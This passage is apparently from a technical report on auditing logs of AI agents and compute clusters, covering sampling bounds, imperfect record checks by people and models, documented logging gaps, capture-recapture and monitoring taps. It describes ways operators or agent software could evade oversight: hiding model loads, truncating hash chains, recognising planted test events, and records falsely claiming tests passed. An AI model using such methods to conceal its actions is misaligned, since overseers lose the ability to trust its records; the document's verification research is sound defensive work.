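The auditor has to choose a sampling plan before she starts. GAO tells auditors not to use the ordinary tables to evaluate a sample they enlarged after finding too many errors. Suppose the tolerable error rate is 5%, and an auditor plans to accept a log if she finds no errors in 59 checks. When she finds one, she extends the sample to 93, the size for a plan that allows one error, and accepts the log if she finds no more. A log with a true error rate of exactly 5% has just under a 5% chance of passing at the first stage, and the extension adds 2.6 percentage points. The risk of wrongly accepting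 the log is then about 7.5%, although each stage looks like a test at 95% confidence.

### Checks that make mistakes

All these calculations assume that the auditor recognises every error in her sample. IAASA classes a failure to recognise one as non-sampling risk, which a larger sample does not remove. An imperfect check has a sensitivity, which is the probability that it flags a wrong record, and a false-alarm rate, which is the probability that it flags a correct one.

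The share of records that the check flags is a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected error rate:

p = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Dai and colleagues measured both probabilities for people and AI models who read records of AI agents' work. They took 115 records and made a copy of each with one omission, rewrite or fabrication. A reader saw either the original or the altered copy and had to decide, without the outside ledger, whether anyone had altered it.

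The researchers repaired their alteration script over five rounds, until a Claude model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, not significantly better than chance. A DeepSeek model picked it 60.9% of the time, which was significantly better than chance. The human result is a majority vote of three annotators on each copy. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to an audit of 300 records.

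| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Originals flagged | False alarms expected in 300 sound records | 95% bound if follow-up confirms no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 16 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 125 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 60 | 2.0% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% | 29 | 2.7% |

Suppose the auditor gives 300 records to Claude, investigates each one it flags, and finds only false alarms. This result puts an upper bound of 0.99% on the share of records that are both wrong and flagged. Claude would miss about half of any wrong records, so she divides by its sensitivity of 49%, which gives an upper bound of 2.0% on the share that are wrong. Dai and colleagues' 95% interval for that sensitivity runs from 40% to 58%, and at 40% the bound would be 2.5%.

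Gemini's higher sensitivity gives a tighter bound, but the auditor would have to investigate about 125 sound records to get it. If each investigation requires asking the storage company, she might do better to skip the reader and compare a random sample directly with the second record.

The correction formula is for an auditor who cannot investigate the flags. Suppose Claude flags 18 of the 300 records, or 6%. With the rounded rates in the table, the formula gives (6 − 5) / (49 − 5), or about 2.3% altered. This estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the rates. Using the unrounded rates, 48.7% and 5.2%, lowers it to 1.8%. The 95% interval for Claude's false-alarm rate is wide, from 2.4% to 10.9%, because the rate comes from only 115 originals. A false-alarm rate of 2.4% would imply that 7.8% of the records were altered, and any rate above 6% would give a negative answer, so the 18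 flags are compatible with a log in which nobody altered anything. When errors are rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, and a small error in the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the estimate.

Sensitivity also depends on the type of error. Claude flagged 66% of the copies with an item added, but only 39% of those with an item removed and 39% of those with an item rewritten. The human majority did worst on rewrites, flagging 25%. The average of 49% applies to another set of records only if its errors come in similar proportions. If an operator only removed items, the auditor should use 39%, and Claude's bound would rise from 2.0% to 2.5%.

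Changing the records and the question can alter the rates even more. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues asked two of the models whether records from a single agent program faithfully described its runs. Claude flagged 5 of 13 honest records as unfaithful, a far higher false-alarm rate than before, and flagged 7 of 14 records from which the program had omitted a reply. DeepSeek flagged 11 of 14 honest records but only 8 of 14 incomplete ones. Its false-alarm rate was higher than its sensitivity, so its flags were useless for estimating how many records were incomplete.

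An auditor should therefore not use these figures for a log of model loads, whose entries are much shorter and simpler than an agent's record. She needs to test her own check on similar entries, using the same instructions. One way is to add some entries with known errors and some known to be sound to the sample, without telling the person or model doing the checking which they are.

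## Events that never reach the log

An event may be missing from the log because the logging software did not detect the action, lost the record before storing it, or left it out, or because someone deleted the entry later. The cause matters to an auditor because only some of these failures leave traces.

### Actions that bypass the logger

A logger records only the actions that pass through it. If the cluster's serving software writes an entry for each model it loads, an engineer can still load a model without creating an entry by logging in to a server and starting a different program. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes the same gap for AI agents. The paper's system identifies each agent, decides whether to allow its action and signs a record of the decision. This process starts only when the agent contacts the system, so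 an agent that never does so leaves no record there.

Software can also fail to log events that its documentation says it logs. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports tests of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. In August 2025, the researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited a day for the records to arrive, and compared them with Microsoft's list of logged activities. Four kinds of change had left no record: changing how users sign in, changing the settings of a log that can include conversations, sharing the agent, and publishing a new version. Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have opened it to anonymous users and turned off its conversation log without leaving an audit record, and later conversations would also have gone unrecorded.

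Microsoft had fixed all four by October. But in November, Datadog Security Labs found that changes to the sign-in and conversation-log settings no longer produced records reliably. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. An auditor who tested the logger in October would have found nothing wrong, so a test result needs a date and may not hold a month later.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot case

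Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a company's files for a user. The audit log should show which files it read. In July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, noticed that the log sometimes didn't properly record Copilot's access to a file it had used.

Published accounts differ on what was missing from the log. Korman's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, published by Pistachio, calls the log "empty" in these cases but elsewhere calls it "incomplete". AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* describes an access with no log entries, but its only source is Korman's article. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, which also draws on Korman's article, describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. The site ran its own test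 only after the fix, when the file details appeared correctly. In all three accounts, the log did not show which file Copilot had read. It is unclear whether the log still showed that the user had been talking to Copilot.

Whether an entry without a file name counts toward the omission rate depends on what the logging rule requires. If the rule requires an entry for every file access, such an entry counts as an omission, just as a missing entry does, because nobody can match it to a particular access. If the rule requires only an entry for every conversation, the entry is incomplete but not missing. It would also be more useful to an investigator than no entry, because it would at least show when the user was active.

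Pistachio says that the fault could occur by accident and that another researcher had reported it to Microsoft a year earlier. Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August and did not plan to notify customers. The case shows that such omissions happen in a widely used AI product, but none of the three accounts includes an estimate of the share of file accesses that went unrecorded.

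### Records lost on the way to storage

A logging system can lose the record of an action it has detected. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured this loss in a prototype that controls what AI agents may do and appends each decision to a shared file. When two processes wrote to the file at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error message. With eight processes, the loss rose to 31.32%. Some lines were also damaged, and the software that read the file silently skipped them unless it was configured to count them.

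These rates describe one prototype under load and would not apply to a log that receives one entry every few minutes. But a test with one writer could make the same software look much better than it is, so an auditor should ask how busy the system was during any logging test.

The best-known recent loss of cloud logs happened at Microsoft in September 2024. According to the company's preliminary review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, some monitoring agents (small programs that collect data, not AI agents) began malfunctioning when uploading log data at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September. A fix for a different bug in Microsoft's log collection service triggered the failure. A customer notice quoted by Business Insider gives the period as 2 to 19 September, but some services were affected for longer. Mitiga, a security company, lists potentially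 incomplete records for Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, from 5 September, with a full resolution expected by 3 October.

Microsoft called the data "partially incomplete" in a statement reported by Cybersecurity Dive. That phrase and a pair of dates are not enough to calculate an omission rate. The description would fit a loss of 1% of the records over those 17 days or a loss of 90%. A customer who searched the surviving sign-in records for an intruder and found nothing would have learned little without knowing which figure was closer.

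### Acknowledging an action too early

Software often writes a record to memory first and to disk later. If the system tells its user that an action is complete and the power fails before the record reaches the disk, the record is lost even though the action happened. Beshane (2026) points out in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that no queue or cryptographic proof can remove this risk. The system has to wait for the disk before reporting completion or accept that a crash may erase some records.

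Beshane measured the cost of waiting in a prototype that applies a policy to requests for an AI system and signs a record of each decision. These are the results on one computer with four threads:

| Setting | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy decision with no record | 0.001 milliseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, no wait for the disk | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
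| Signed record, wait for the data to reach the disk | 16 milliseconds | 240 |
| Signed record, wait for the data and file details | 16 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made the system more than 100 times slower, which gives a service with thousands of requests per second a strong reason to acknowledge early. The cluster's operator has no good reason to risk losing records in a crash, because even at 240 records per second the software could store all 10,000 of the month's records in about 42 seconds.

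If the software stores the entry first and the server crashes before loading the model, the log contains an entry for a load that never happened. One solution is to write one entry before the load and another after it. If the second entry is missing, the outcome of the load is uncertain.

### Records that the software leaves out

Some omissions result from how the software decides what to save. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent 28 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model made 412 tool calls in these runs, and 37 of them (9.0%) were missing from the saved records. The missing calls were spread over the 19 incomplete runs mentioned earlier.

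The researchers traced 21 of the missing calls to replies in which the model made several calls at once, which SWE-agent does not accept. Another 14 included a setting that SWE-agent does not recognise. In both cases, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model to try again, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Two missing calls remain unexplained.

The 35 rejected calls count as omissions if the logging rule covers everything the model tried to do, but not if it covers only commands that ran. The broader rule seems better for safety investigations, since an attempt at something dangerous is important evidence even when the software blocks it.

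The model also affected how often the fault appeared, even though SWE-agent's code stayed the same. An automatic comparison with a ledger kept outside SWE-agent found misleading records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. The comparison missed some of the smaller gaps, which is why the GPT-5.5 figure is below 19. An operator who switches models should therefore measure the omission rate again. The choice of agent program mattered even more. Of 365 unaltered records from five agent programs, 33 were misleading, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

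A hash chain does not detect this kind of omission. Dai and colleagues added one to the records of aider, another coding program, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply, and in another 14 it added a claim, which the model had not written, that all the tests had passed. The outside ledger exposed every change, but the chain verified in all 28 runs because aider computed each hash from whatever it had written. The experiment does not measure how often real programs falsify their records.

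The researchers also looked for better protection in the source code of 16 programs for running agents, namely a log that an outsider could check against something the program had not written. None of them had one. Three kept a log designed for auditing, but its reader had to trust the program, and the other 13 had no log designed for auditing.

Claude Sonnet 5 read each program's code three times and had to quote the file and line that supported its verdict. A DeepSeek model agreed on 15 of the 16 programs, and neither model passed any of them. Human annotators checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one, so it depends on the two models having read the code correctly. Four of the programs had little or no development activity in the previous year, and the audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code. Operators can also add their own external record,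 so a deployment may be better protected than the program it uses.

### A log cut short

A hash chain is most vulnerable to deletions at its end. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) note in *BioFirewall*, a paper on screening AI-generated plans for genome editing, that the first part of a valid chain is always a valid chain. If the cluster's operator deleted the last 60 of the chain's 9,960 entries, the other 9,900 would still verify. To notice the deletion, a verifier needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source that the operator doesn't control.

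A witnessed checkpoint makes it possible to detect the deletion of entries it covers. Just before the next checkpoint, the cluster's operator could usually delete only a handful of entries unnoticed if checkpoints are hourly, but could delete nearly all of them if checkpoints are monthly.

Logs also end early by accident. Dai and colleagues found that 14 of their 365 records lacked the final item because the run had reached its time limit or crashed. The shortened record alone does not show whether the cause was a crash or a deliberate deletion. Recovery software can make the cause harder to determine. When Beshane's prototype restarts, it removes an incomplete final record, which is sensible after a power failure. Operators of such software should log each repair so that auditors can compare the repairs with known crashes.

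### Changes between snapshots

Hourly measurements can miss an unapproved model that runs for 40 minutes. If the model's start time is unrelated to the measurement schedule, the probability of detecting it is 40/60, or 67%. For a five-minute run, the probability is 8%. An operator who knows the schedule can reduce the probability to zero by running the model between measurements.

The verifier can prevent this by demanding measurements at random times. If the demands average one an hour and arrive independently of each other, the probability of at least one during the 40 minutes is:

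1 − e^(−40/60) = 49%

This is lower than 67%, but the operator cannot reduce it by choosing a better moment. The method works only if each demand leads to a new measurement.

Measuring at every change would avoid the problem, but someone has to identify every place a change can occur. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that an agent consists of a model, tools, software libraries and other parts, any of which may change between requests. A logger could therefore record every action correctly while the agent ran on a library that an attacker had replaced.

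### Why the log alone cannot confirm compliance

Suppose the operator claims that every load in the month used an approved model. The log verifies, and every entry names an approved model. The proof by Zhao that compares two identical logs also shows that this is not enough to confirm the claim. It rests on these premises:

- The audited party writes and may sign its own records. It can omit an action but never records one that it did not take.
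- An independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records.
- A rule for judging the claim is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. It can also return "undecidable".

If the software failed to record the loading of an unapproved model, the log would look the same as if every load had used an approved model. A rule that reads only the log cannot distinguish these cases, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" for the claim that every load used an approved model, rather than "supported" or "contradicted".

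Relaxing soundness to allow the risk of error that auditors normally accept does not help. Any procedure, even one that uses random sampling, has the same chance of passing two identical logs. If it passes an honest month 95% of the time, it also passes a dishonest month with the same log 95% of the time. An auditor may have good reasons to think that this operator would not hide a load, but those reasons come from outside the log.

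An incomplete log can disprove a claim more easily than it can prove one. If an operator claims to run only approved models, a single authentic entry for an unapproved model contradicts that claim, however many other entries are missing. An auditor should still read the log, because it can expose violations by an operator that is careless or doesn't know about them.

Zhao counts a mail gateway as an independent writer if a different team in the same firm runs it. That is reasonable when a company checks one of its own teams. But when a regulator audits the whole company, both teams belong to the audited party and could work together to omit the same action from both records.

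### Which safeguards reveal which omissions

The proof applies only if a violation could occur without changing any independent record that the auditor reads. A safeguard therefore helps to confirm a claim only if it makes this impossible for at least some actions. The table compares four safeguards, assuming that the auditor can obtain the relevant records.

| Cause of the omission | Sequence numbers | Hardware counter | Signed receipts | Mandatory gateway |
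|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action bypasses the logger | No | Only if the action advances the counter | No | Yes, if the action still passes the gateway |
| Record lost under load | Yes, if the software had numbered it | Yes, if the counter had advanced | Yes, if someone holds a receipt | Yes |
| Crash after acknowledgement | Usually not | Yes, if the counter had advanced | Yes, if someone holds a receipt | Yes |
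| Software leaves the record out | No | Only if the action advances the counter | No | Yes |
| End of the log cut off | No | Yes | Yes, for entries with receipts | Yes |
| Change between snapshots | No | Only if the change advances the counter | No | Only if the change passes the gateway |

**Sequence numbers** reveal when an entry is missing from the middle of the log. Beshane's software does not open a log with a gap in its numbering, and it stops when a write fails instead of moving on to the next number. But an event that never received a number leaves no gap. The audited party also assigns the numbers, so it can renumber the entries before anyone else has seen them.

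A hardware counter is harder to manipulate if the chip only lets it go up. The trusted execution environment could advance such a counter at every load and include the value in its signed report. A missing value would then reveal a deleted entry, and a reading at the end of the month would show whether the last entries were gone. But the counter would not include loads outside the protected area or on machines the auditor did not know about. She would need a reliable list of the operator's machines before she could treat the counters as a complete count.

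Signed receipts work when someone outside the operator keeps them. Beshane's prototype gives each caller a receipt stating the request's identifier, its sequence number and whether the record had reached the disk. The holder can later challenge the operator to produce the matching entry and prove that it is in the log. Customers could hold receipts for their own requests to an AI model. Model loads are harder to cover this way, because the operator's scheduling software requests them and would receive the receipts. An operator that wanted to hide a load could discard both the entry and the receipt.

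A mandatory gateway is a component that every relevant action must pass through and that keeps its own record. It can reveal an omission whatever the cause, provided that the audited party does not control it and cannot bypass it. Dai and colleagues enforced this in 84 runs by confining each agent program to a network whose only exit was a logging proxy. No connection by another route succeeded. The cluster's outside storage service is such a gateway only if servers cannot reload the weights from a copy on their own disks.

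Gateways can also slow or interrupt a service. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that their enforcement point delays every request, and that the system refuses all actions when it fails. An operator may prefer to let actions through during a failure to keep its service available. The gateway's record would then omit those actions, and an auditor relying on it would need to know when each failure began and ended.

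## Estimating the number of missing events

An auditor can estimate an omission rate by comparing the log with a second record, by measuring how much two incomplete records overlap, or by causing a known number of events and counting how many reach the log. All three methods work well for accidental losses but less well when an operator deliberately hides events, and none can count events missing from every record the auditor has.

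### Comparing two records in both directions

An auditor who has both records in full can check every event in the second record against the log, and every log entry against the second record, instead of testing samples. Unmatched log entries may be false, but they may also be real events that the second record missed. If the storage company had failed to record 200 of the cluster's loads, nearly 200 true log entries would look false. Many unmatched log entries are therefore a reason to doubt the second record before using it to calculate an omission rate.

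Zhao recommends this two-way comparison for checking any claim that an operator logs every external action. Both records should contain a shared identifier and the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. Otherwise, the auditor may not be able to tell which of two similar emails is missing.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on AI agents. For their outside ledger, a proxy logs every message between the agent program and the model, and a monitor logs every process start and file change on the machine. The researchers divided each agent's record into units: a piece of text from the model, the arguments of a tool call, or a tool's output. One check finds units in the ledger that are missing from the record, and a reverse check finds units in the record that are missing from the ledger, which exposes fabrications and rewrites. Each record format needs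 its own rule for finding the units, and some formats need exemptions for text that the agent program legitimately writes itself.

The researchers changed one unit in each of a set of records and ran the checks on one record at a time, as an auditor would. The first set in the table comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro runs that they held out when they wrote the rules for finding units. The second comes from GPT-5.5 runs, for which they fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The intervals come from applying the exact method to their counts.

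| | Held-out records | All rules fixed first |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| Rewrites found | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| Fabrications found | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| All alterations found | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |
| Detection rate (95% interval) | 94.8% (89.0% to 98.1%) | 97.0% (89.5% to 99.6%) |
| Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check | 37 of 115, later 1 of 115 | 0 of 84 |

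This is far better than any reader did without the ledger at a similar false-alarm rate. Claude, for example, noticed about half of the alterations.

False alarms fell from 37 to one because the researchers added exemptions after reading the held-out records. A tool's output normally passes through the proxy on its way back to the model, but a run's last output doesn't, because the run is over. That output is therefore in the record but not in the proxy's log, and the reverse check reports it as a fabrication. The researchers had foreseen this problem for one program, cline, and written an exemption. They then extended it to two more programs, including SWE-agent, where the problem had caused false alarms on 27 of 28 records. They also added an exemption for error messages that another program, aider, writes into its record and sends to the model in the next prompt.

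The new exemptions are sensible, and they depend on the record's structure, not its wording. But the researchers had adjusted the rules to fit those same records, so 1 in 115 is not a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate. An auditor who meets an unfamiliar format could easily get a result closer to 37. Exemptions also let some rewrites go undetected. The checks missed one rewrite in the GPT-5.5 runs, which changed a failed test to a passed one in a run's last output, where the exemption applies.

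The result for the GPT-5.5 runs is more trustworthy because nobody could adjust the rules afterwards. With no false alarms in 84 records, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 3.5%. Dai and colleagues later ran cline and a fifth program, opencode, under the same rules. The reverse check raised no false alarms on 56 more unaltered records, and the two checks found 52 of 56 alterations. To make sure the rules were not too lax, the researchers also compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger from a run of a different task, and the check flagged every one.

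The 3.5% bound assumes a random sample, but the 84 records came from three programs doing the same 14 tasks. False alarms tend to affect either nearly all of a program's records, as SWE-agent's 27 did, or almost none, so the rate for a new program could be much higher.

The detection rates may also be too optimistic for omissions that occur naturally. The check detected 28 (76%) of the 37 tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records of the GPT-5.5 runs, compared with 29 of the 30 omissions that the researchers introduced. The check ignores text shorter than 20 characters, which may explain some of the difference. An auditor who counted only the check's findings would have estimated the omission rate at 6.8% instead of 9.0%.

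A bad matching rule can also count messages as missing when they are not. Opencode keeps its records in a database, but the researchers' scoring script searched a text export that formats each message differently than the ledger does. The script reported between 7 and 36 missing messages in each of the 28 unaltered records. When the researchers read the database itself, they found none missing.

### Choosing the second record

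In these experiments, the same people ran the agent programs and the ledger, so the ledger can serve as a second record for auditing the agent program but not for auditing the operator. An auditor checking the operator would do better with copies of the model calls held by the model provider. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. For the later runs with cline and opencode, however, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. An operator that runs its own models, like the one with the cluster, has no outside provider that holds copies.

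A second record is also more useful when it is made close to an action's effect than when it depends on messages about the action. In 11 runs, the researchers' code changed a failed test result to a pass before the result reached either the model or the agent's record. The proxy logged the false result too, so its log agreed with the agent's record. The monitor on the machine had logged the exit code (a number that a process returns when it ends), which showed the failure in all 11 runs. The monitor raised no alarm in 14 runs without the change.

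Added delay and storage are weak objections to keeping such a record for an AI agent. The proxy added about a millisecond to a typical model call. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much storage as the agents' records, though the researchers calculated that 1.08 times would have been enough.

### Estimating from an overlap

Often the second record covers only some of the events. Capture-recapture, a method for estimating the size of a population from incomplete lists, began as a way to count wild animals. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) note that researchers now also use the method to monitor infectious diseases and to estimate the extent of modern slavery, in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*.

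For an illustrative example, suppose that an agent's log has 9,000 events, all of them real. A gateway run by another company recorded 1,000 events from the same period, and 985 events appear in both records. The basic formula, called the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of events on both, and N is the estimated total. N is 9,000 × 1,000 / 985, or about 9,137 events, so the log is missing about 137 events, an omission rate of 1.5%.

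The auditor could have calculated the same rate without the formula. The log is missing 15 of the 1,000 events that the gateway recorded, or 1.5%, and the formula assumes that it is missing the same share of the events that the gateway didn't record. Capture-recapture adds an estimate of the total number of events.

If the two lists have no events in common, the formula divides by zero, and when the overlap is small it tends to overestimate. Chapman's correction adds one to each count:

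N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

It comes from *Some properties of the hypergeometric distribution with applications to zoological sample censuses* (1951), published by the University of California Press. In the example, it changes the estimate by less than one event. The usual formula for its variance is:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

This gives a standard error of about 34 events and a 95% interval of 9,071 to 9,203, which corresponds to an omission rate of 0.8% to 2.2%. The exact method, applied to 15 missing events in 1,000, gives 0.8% to 2.5%. The exact interval is safer because the first interval relies on a normal approximation that is poor when few events are missing.

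### Assumptions behind the overlap

The most important assumption is that an event's inclusion in one record doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. *On the Population Size Estimation from Dual-record System* (2015), which describes how statisticians use the same method to estimate how many people a census missed, calls this causal independence. Doerfler and colleagues say this assumption is often difficult to meet.

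Suppose that in the example another 200 events bypassed both the log and the gateway, perhaps because an engineer used a direct connection. None of the three counts changes, so the estimate stays at 9,137 events, with 1.5% missing from the log. The true total is 9,337, and the log is missing 337 of them, or 3.6%. With 1,000 such events, the true omission rate would be 11.2%, but the estimate would still be 1.5%. The confidence interval would not widen, because it accounts only for chance variation in the overlap.

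*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applied a keyword search and a semantic search to 2,000 prediction markets. The searches flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common, from which Chapman's formula estimates a total of 91, with an interval of 78 to 104. But the two searches are likely to find the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones, which would make the estimate too low. The paper therefore treats it as a diagnostic rather than a count.

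The estimate can also be too high. If the gateway takes over only when the main logging software is down, most of the gateway's events will be missing from the log. The estimate can also be wrong if the gateway handles only one kind of action. For example, if it carries only emails, and the logger loses 1.5% of emails but 5% of file changes, the estimate will be right for emails but wrong for the log as a whole.

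Both records must also cover the same events over the same period. *From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), which tries the method on astronomical observations, calls this a closed population. According to *Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019), the matching must usually be perfect for the estimate to be unbiased. If the auditor failed to match 10 of the 985 shared events, the estimated omission rate would rise from 1.5% to 2.5%.

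False entries inflate the estimated total but don't change the omission rate, which depends only on the gateway's events. If 90 of the 9,000 entries were false, the estimated total would be too high by about 91 events, and the omission rate would still be 1.5%.

### Making the second list a random sample

The lists are independent if the auditor chooses the second one at random. Doerfler and colleagues call the random list an anchor stream. In their example, existing reports had identified some recurrences of breast cancer among patients in Atlanta, and researchers then reviewed the medical records of a random sample of 200 patients. The existing reports did not need to be representative, because the random sample showed how often they missed a case.

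*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out the conditions for such a sample. The sample must be drawn after the first list closes, so that neither affects the other. Almost everyone selected must be reachable, and the test must be free of errors, although according to the paper this last condition could be relaxed.

An auditor cannot draw a random sample of loads without a list of them, but she can draw a random sample of times. Suppose that an outside company keeps a sealed recording of all activity on the cluster, and that she opens the recordings for a random 10% of the month's 14,400 machine-hours after the operator has published its last checkpoint. She finds 1,000 loads, of which six have no entry. The log has entries for 9,940 real loads, including the ten corrupt ones. The estimator given in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture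 Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adds the cases on the first list to the newly found ones divided by the sampling probability:

N = 9,940 + 6 / 0.1 = 10,000

The estimate is correct here because the illustrative sample happens to contain exactly a tenth of the 60 missing loads. A random sample would usually contain more or fewer. If each load had an independent 10% chance of selection, the standard error would be about 23 loads, which is large compared with 60.

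The estimate is even less reliable if the missing loads are clustered. If all 60 came from three sessions, each within its own machine-hour, there would be a 73% chance that the auditor checked none of those hours and estimated that nothing was missing. Checking shorter recordings from more times would help only if the recordings were short enough to divide each session among several of them.

### Planting events

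An auditor without a second record can create a small one by causing a known number of events and keeping a private list of them. She then checks how many reach the log. If she arranges 300 model loads and finds entries for 298, the estimated rate of missing events is 0.67%, with an upper bound of 2.08%, the same as for two errors in a random sample of 300. Datadog tested Copilot Studio this way.

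The estimate applies only to the routes that the planted events take. If the auditor plants three hundred loads through the serving software, she learns nothing about how many loads go unrecorded when engineers start them by logging in to a server. She should plant events on each route she knows about, roughly in proportion to normal use, but the estimate will still exclude any route she doesn't know about.

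The method also fails if the operator can recognise the planted events. Suppose an operator leaves 2% of its loads out of the log but recognises half of the planted ones and records all of those. The auditor would expect three missing entries in 300 instead of six, and would estimate a rate of 1%. If the operator recognised all 300, she would find every entry and report an upper bound of 0.99%, about half the true rate. Planting more loads would increase her confidence without correcting the error.

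Planted loads are easy to recognise if they come from a new account, use a very small model, or are not followed by customer requests. An auditor can test for this by showing someone who knows the system pairs of events, one planted and one ordinary, and asking which is planted. The results can easily mislead, as they could in the side-by-side test that Dai and colleagues ran on their altered records. The 95% interval for Claude's score runs from 48% to 66%, so Claude may have had some ability to spot the altered copies. DeepSeek picked the altered copy for 80% of fabrications but only 37% of omissions, a large difference that its overall score did not show. An auditor should test each kind of planted event separately and use enough pairs to rule out a modest ability to recognise them.

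Before she starts, she should also give a hash of her list to a third party to prevent later arguments about which events she planted. The hash reveals nothing to the operator as long as the list includes random data so that it can't be guessed.

Some events are much easier to plant than others. Anyone with a customer account can send requests to an AI model, but the cluster's scheduling software starts the model loads. If the software loads models on demand, a request for a rarely used model might trigger a load. The most important event to test is the load of an unapproved model, which a tester could hardly arrange without help from inside the company. Planted events therefore work well for measuring accidental losses but poorly for detecting concealment.

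A similar test can measure the audit instead of the logger. Zhao proposes starting with a complete set of records that contains known violations, deleting fields, entries or the whole independent record, and then signing the shortened log again. The test, which Zhao has not run, would count how often the auditor reaches the right verdict, including "undecidable" when the evidence is gone.

### Monitoring a whole cluster

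The log, the gateway and the planted events can all miss a load on an unmonitored route. Researchers studying how countries might verify agreements on AI have proposed physical measurements that are harder to bypass.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose network taps on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. The process would run as follows:

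1. The tap hashes all traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator stores the traffic itself.
3. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility reruns the declared work and checks that it produces the same data.

The hashes act as a second record, because any traffic that the declared work does not explain will fail the check. Optical splitters let the operator confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, so the two sides do not need a processor that both trust. The device also rewrites parts of each packet's header and changes the packet's timing, because an operator could otherwise use them to send out hidden information that the hashes do not cover.

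Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would detect misreporting of 0.1% of records with 96% probability. This figure comes from the same formula used for a random sample of log entries, not from tests of a working device. It assumes that a challenge always exposes a misreported record. If reruns exposed only half of the misreported records they checked, the probability would fall to 80%. Detecting misreporting by rerunning a model is difficult because AI models do not always produce exactly the same output from the same input.

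If the records are of equal size, 0.1% of them amounts to about one terabyte a day on a fully used link of 100 gigabits per second, which the paper describes as typical at the edge of a data centre.

The design also requires physical monitoring of the building to ensure that no link is left untapped. A tap at the edge of the cluster can detect the results of undeclared work only when they leave the cluster. If the operator keeps a copy of an unapproved model inside, loading it sends nothing through the tap. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps between the servers, which could record the data used in the computation itself.

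Power measurements could provide another check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a form of compute accounting in which the verifier estimates a data centre's total computation from measurements such as power use, then compares it with the total the operator declared. A gap suggests undeclared work. The verifier must know how much power the declared work should need, because an operator could otherwise pretend that this work runs inefficiently and use the excess power for something else. The paper lists estimating that power need among the unsolved problems.

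Working out what the chips are doing from power use alone is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult when the operator is a state trying to cheat. They think it could be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code, which would provide correctly labelled examples.

There seem to be no published detection or false-alarm rates for taps or power meters used in this way on a whole AI cluster, so an auditor has no measured rates to put into the correction formulas. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies in their report have yet to be built or stress-tested.

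Power accounting would in any case be too coarse to find a single missing load. Suppose, for illustration, that meters could establish the cluster's total computation to within 2%. That margin is 288 of the month's 14,400 machine-hours, while an unapproved model running on one server for 40 minutes uses less than one. The method is better suited to large training runs, and Baker and colleagues limit their report to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

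Measurements at a known data centre cannot detect work at a secret one. Baker and colleagues' methods for detecting secret work include intelligence work, interviews with staff and whistleblower programmes. If a whistleblower revealed that an operator had servers the auditor didn't know about, the auditor would know that her count of events was too low, but not by how much.

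## False entries that carry valid signatures

Software can usually find an accidentally damaged entry because it fails verification, but an entry that was false when it was signed passes every check. Suppose the cluster's log records that server 7 was running the approved model at 14:05, but the server was running a different model. The entry's hash, signature and inclusion proof can all be correct.

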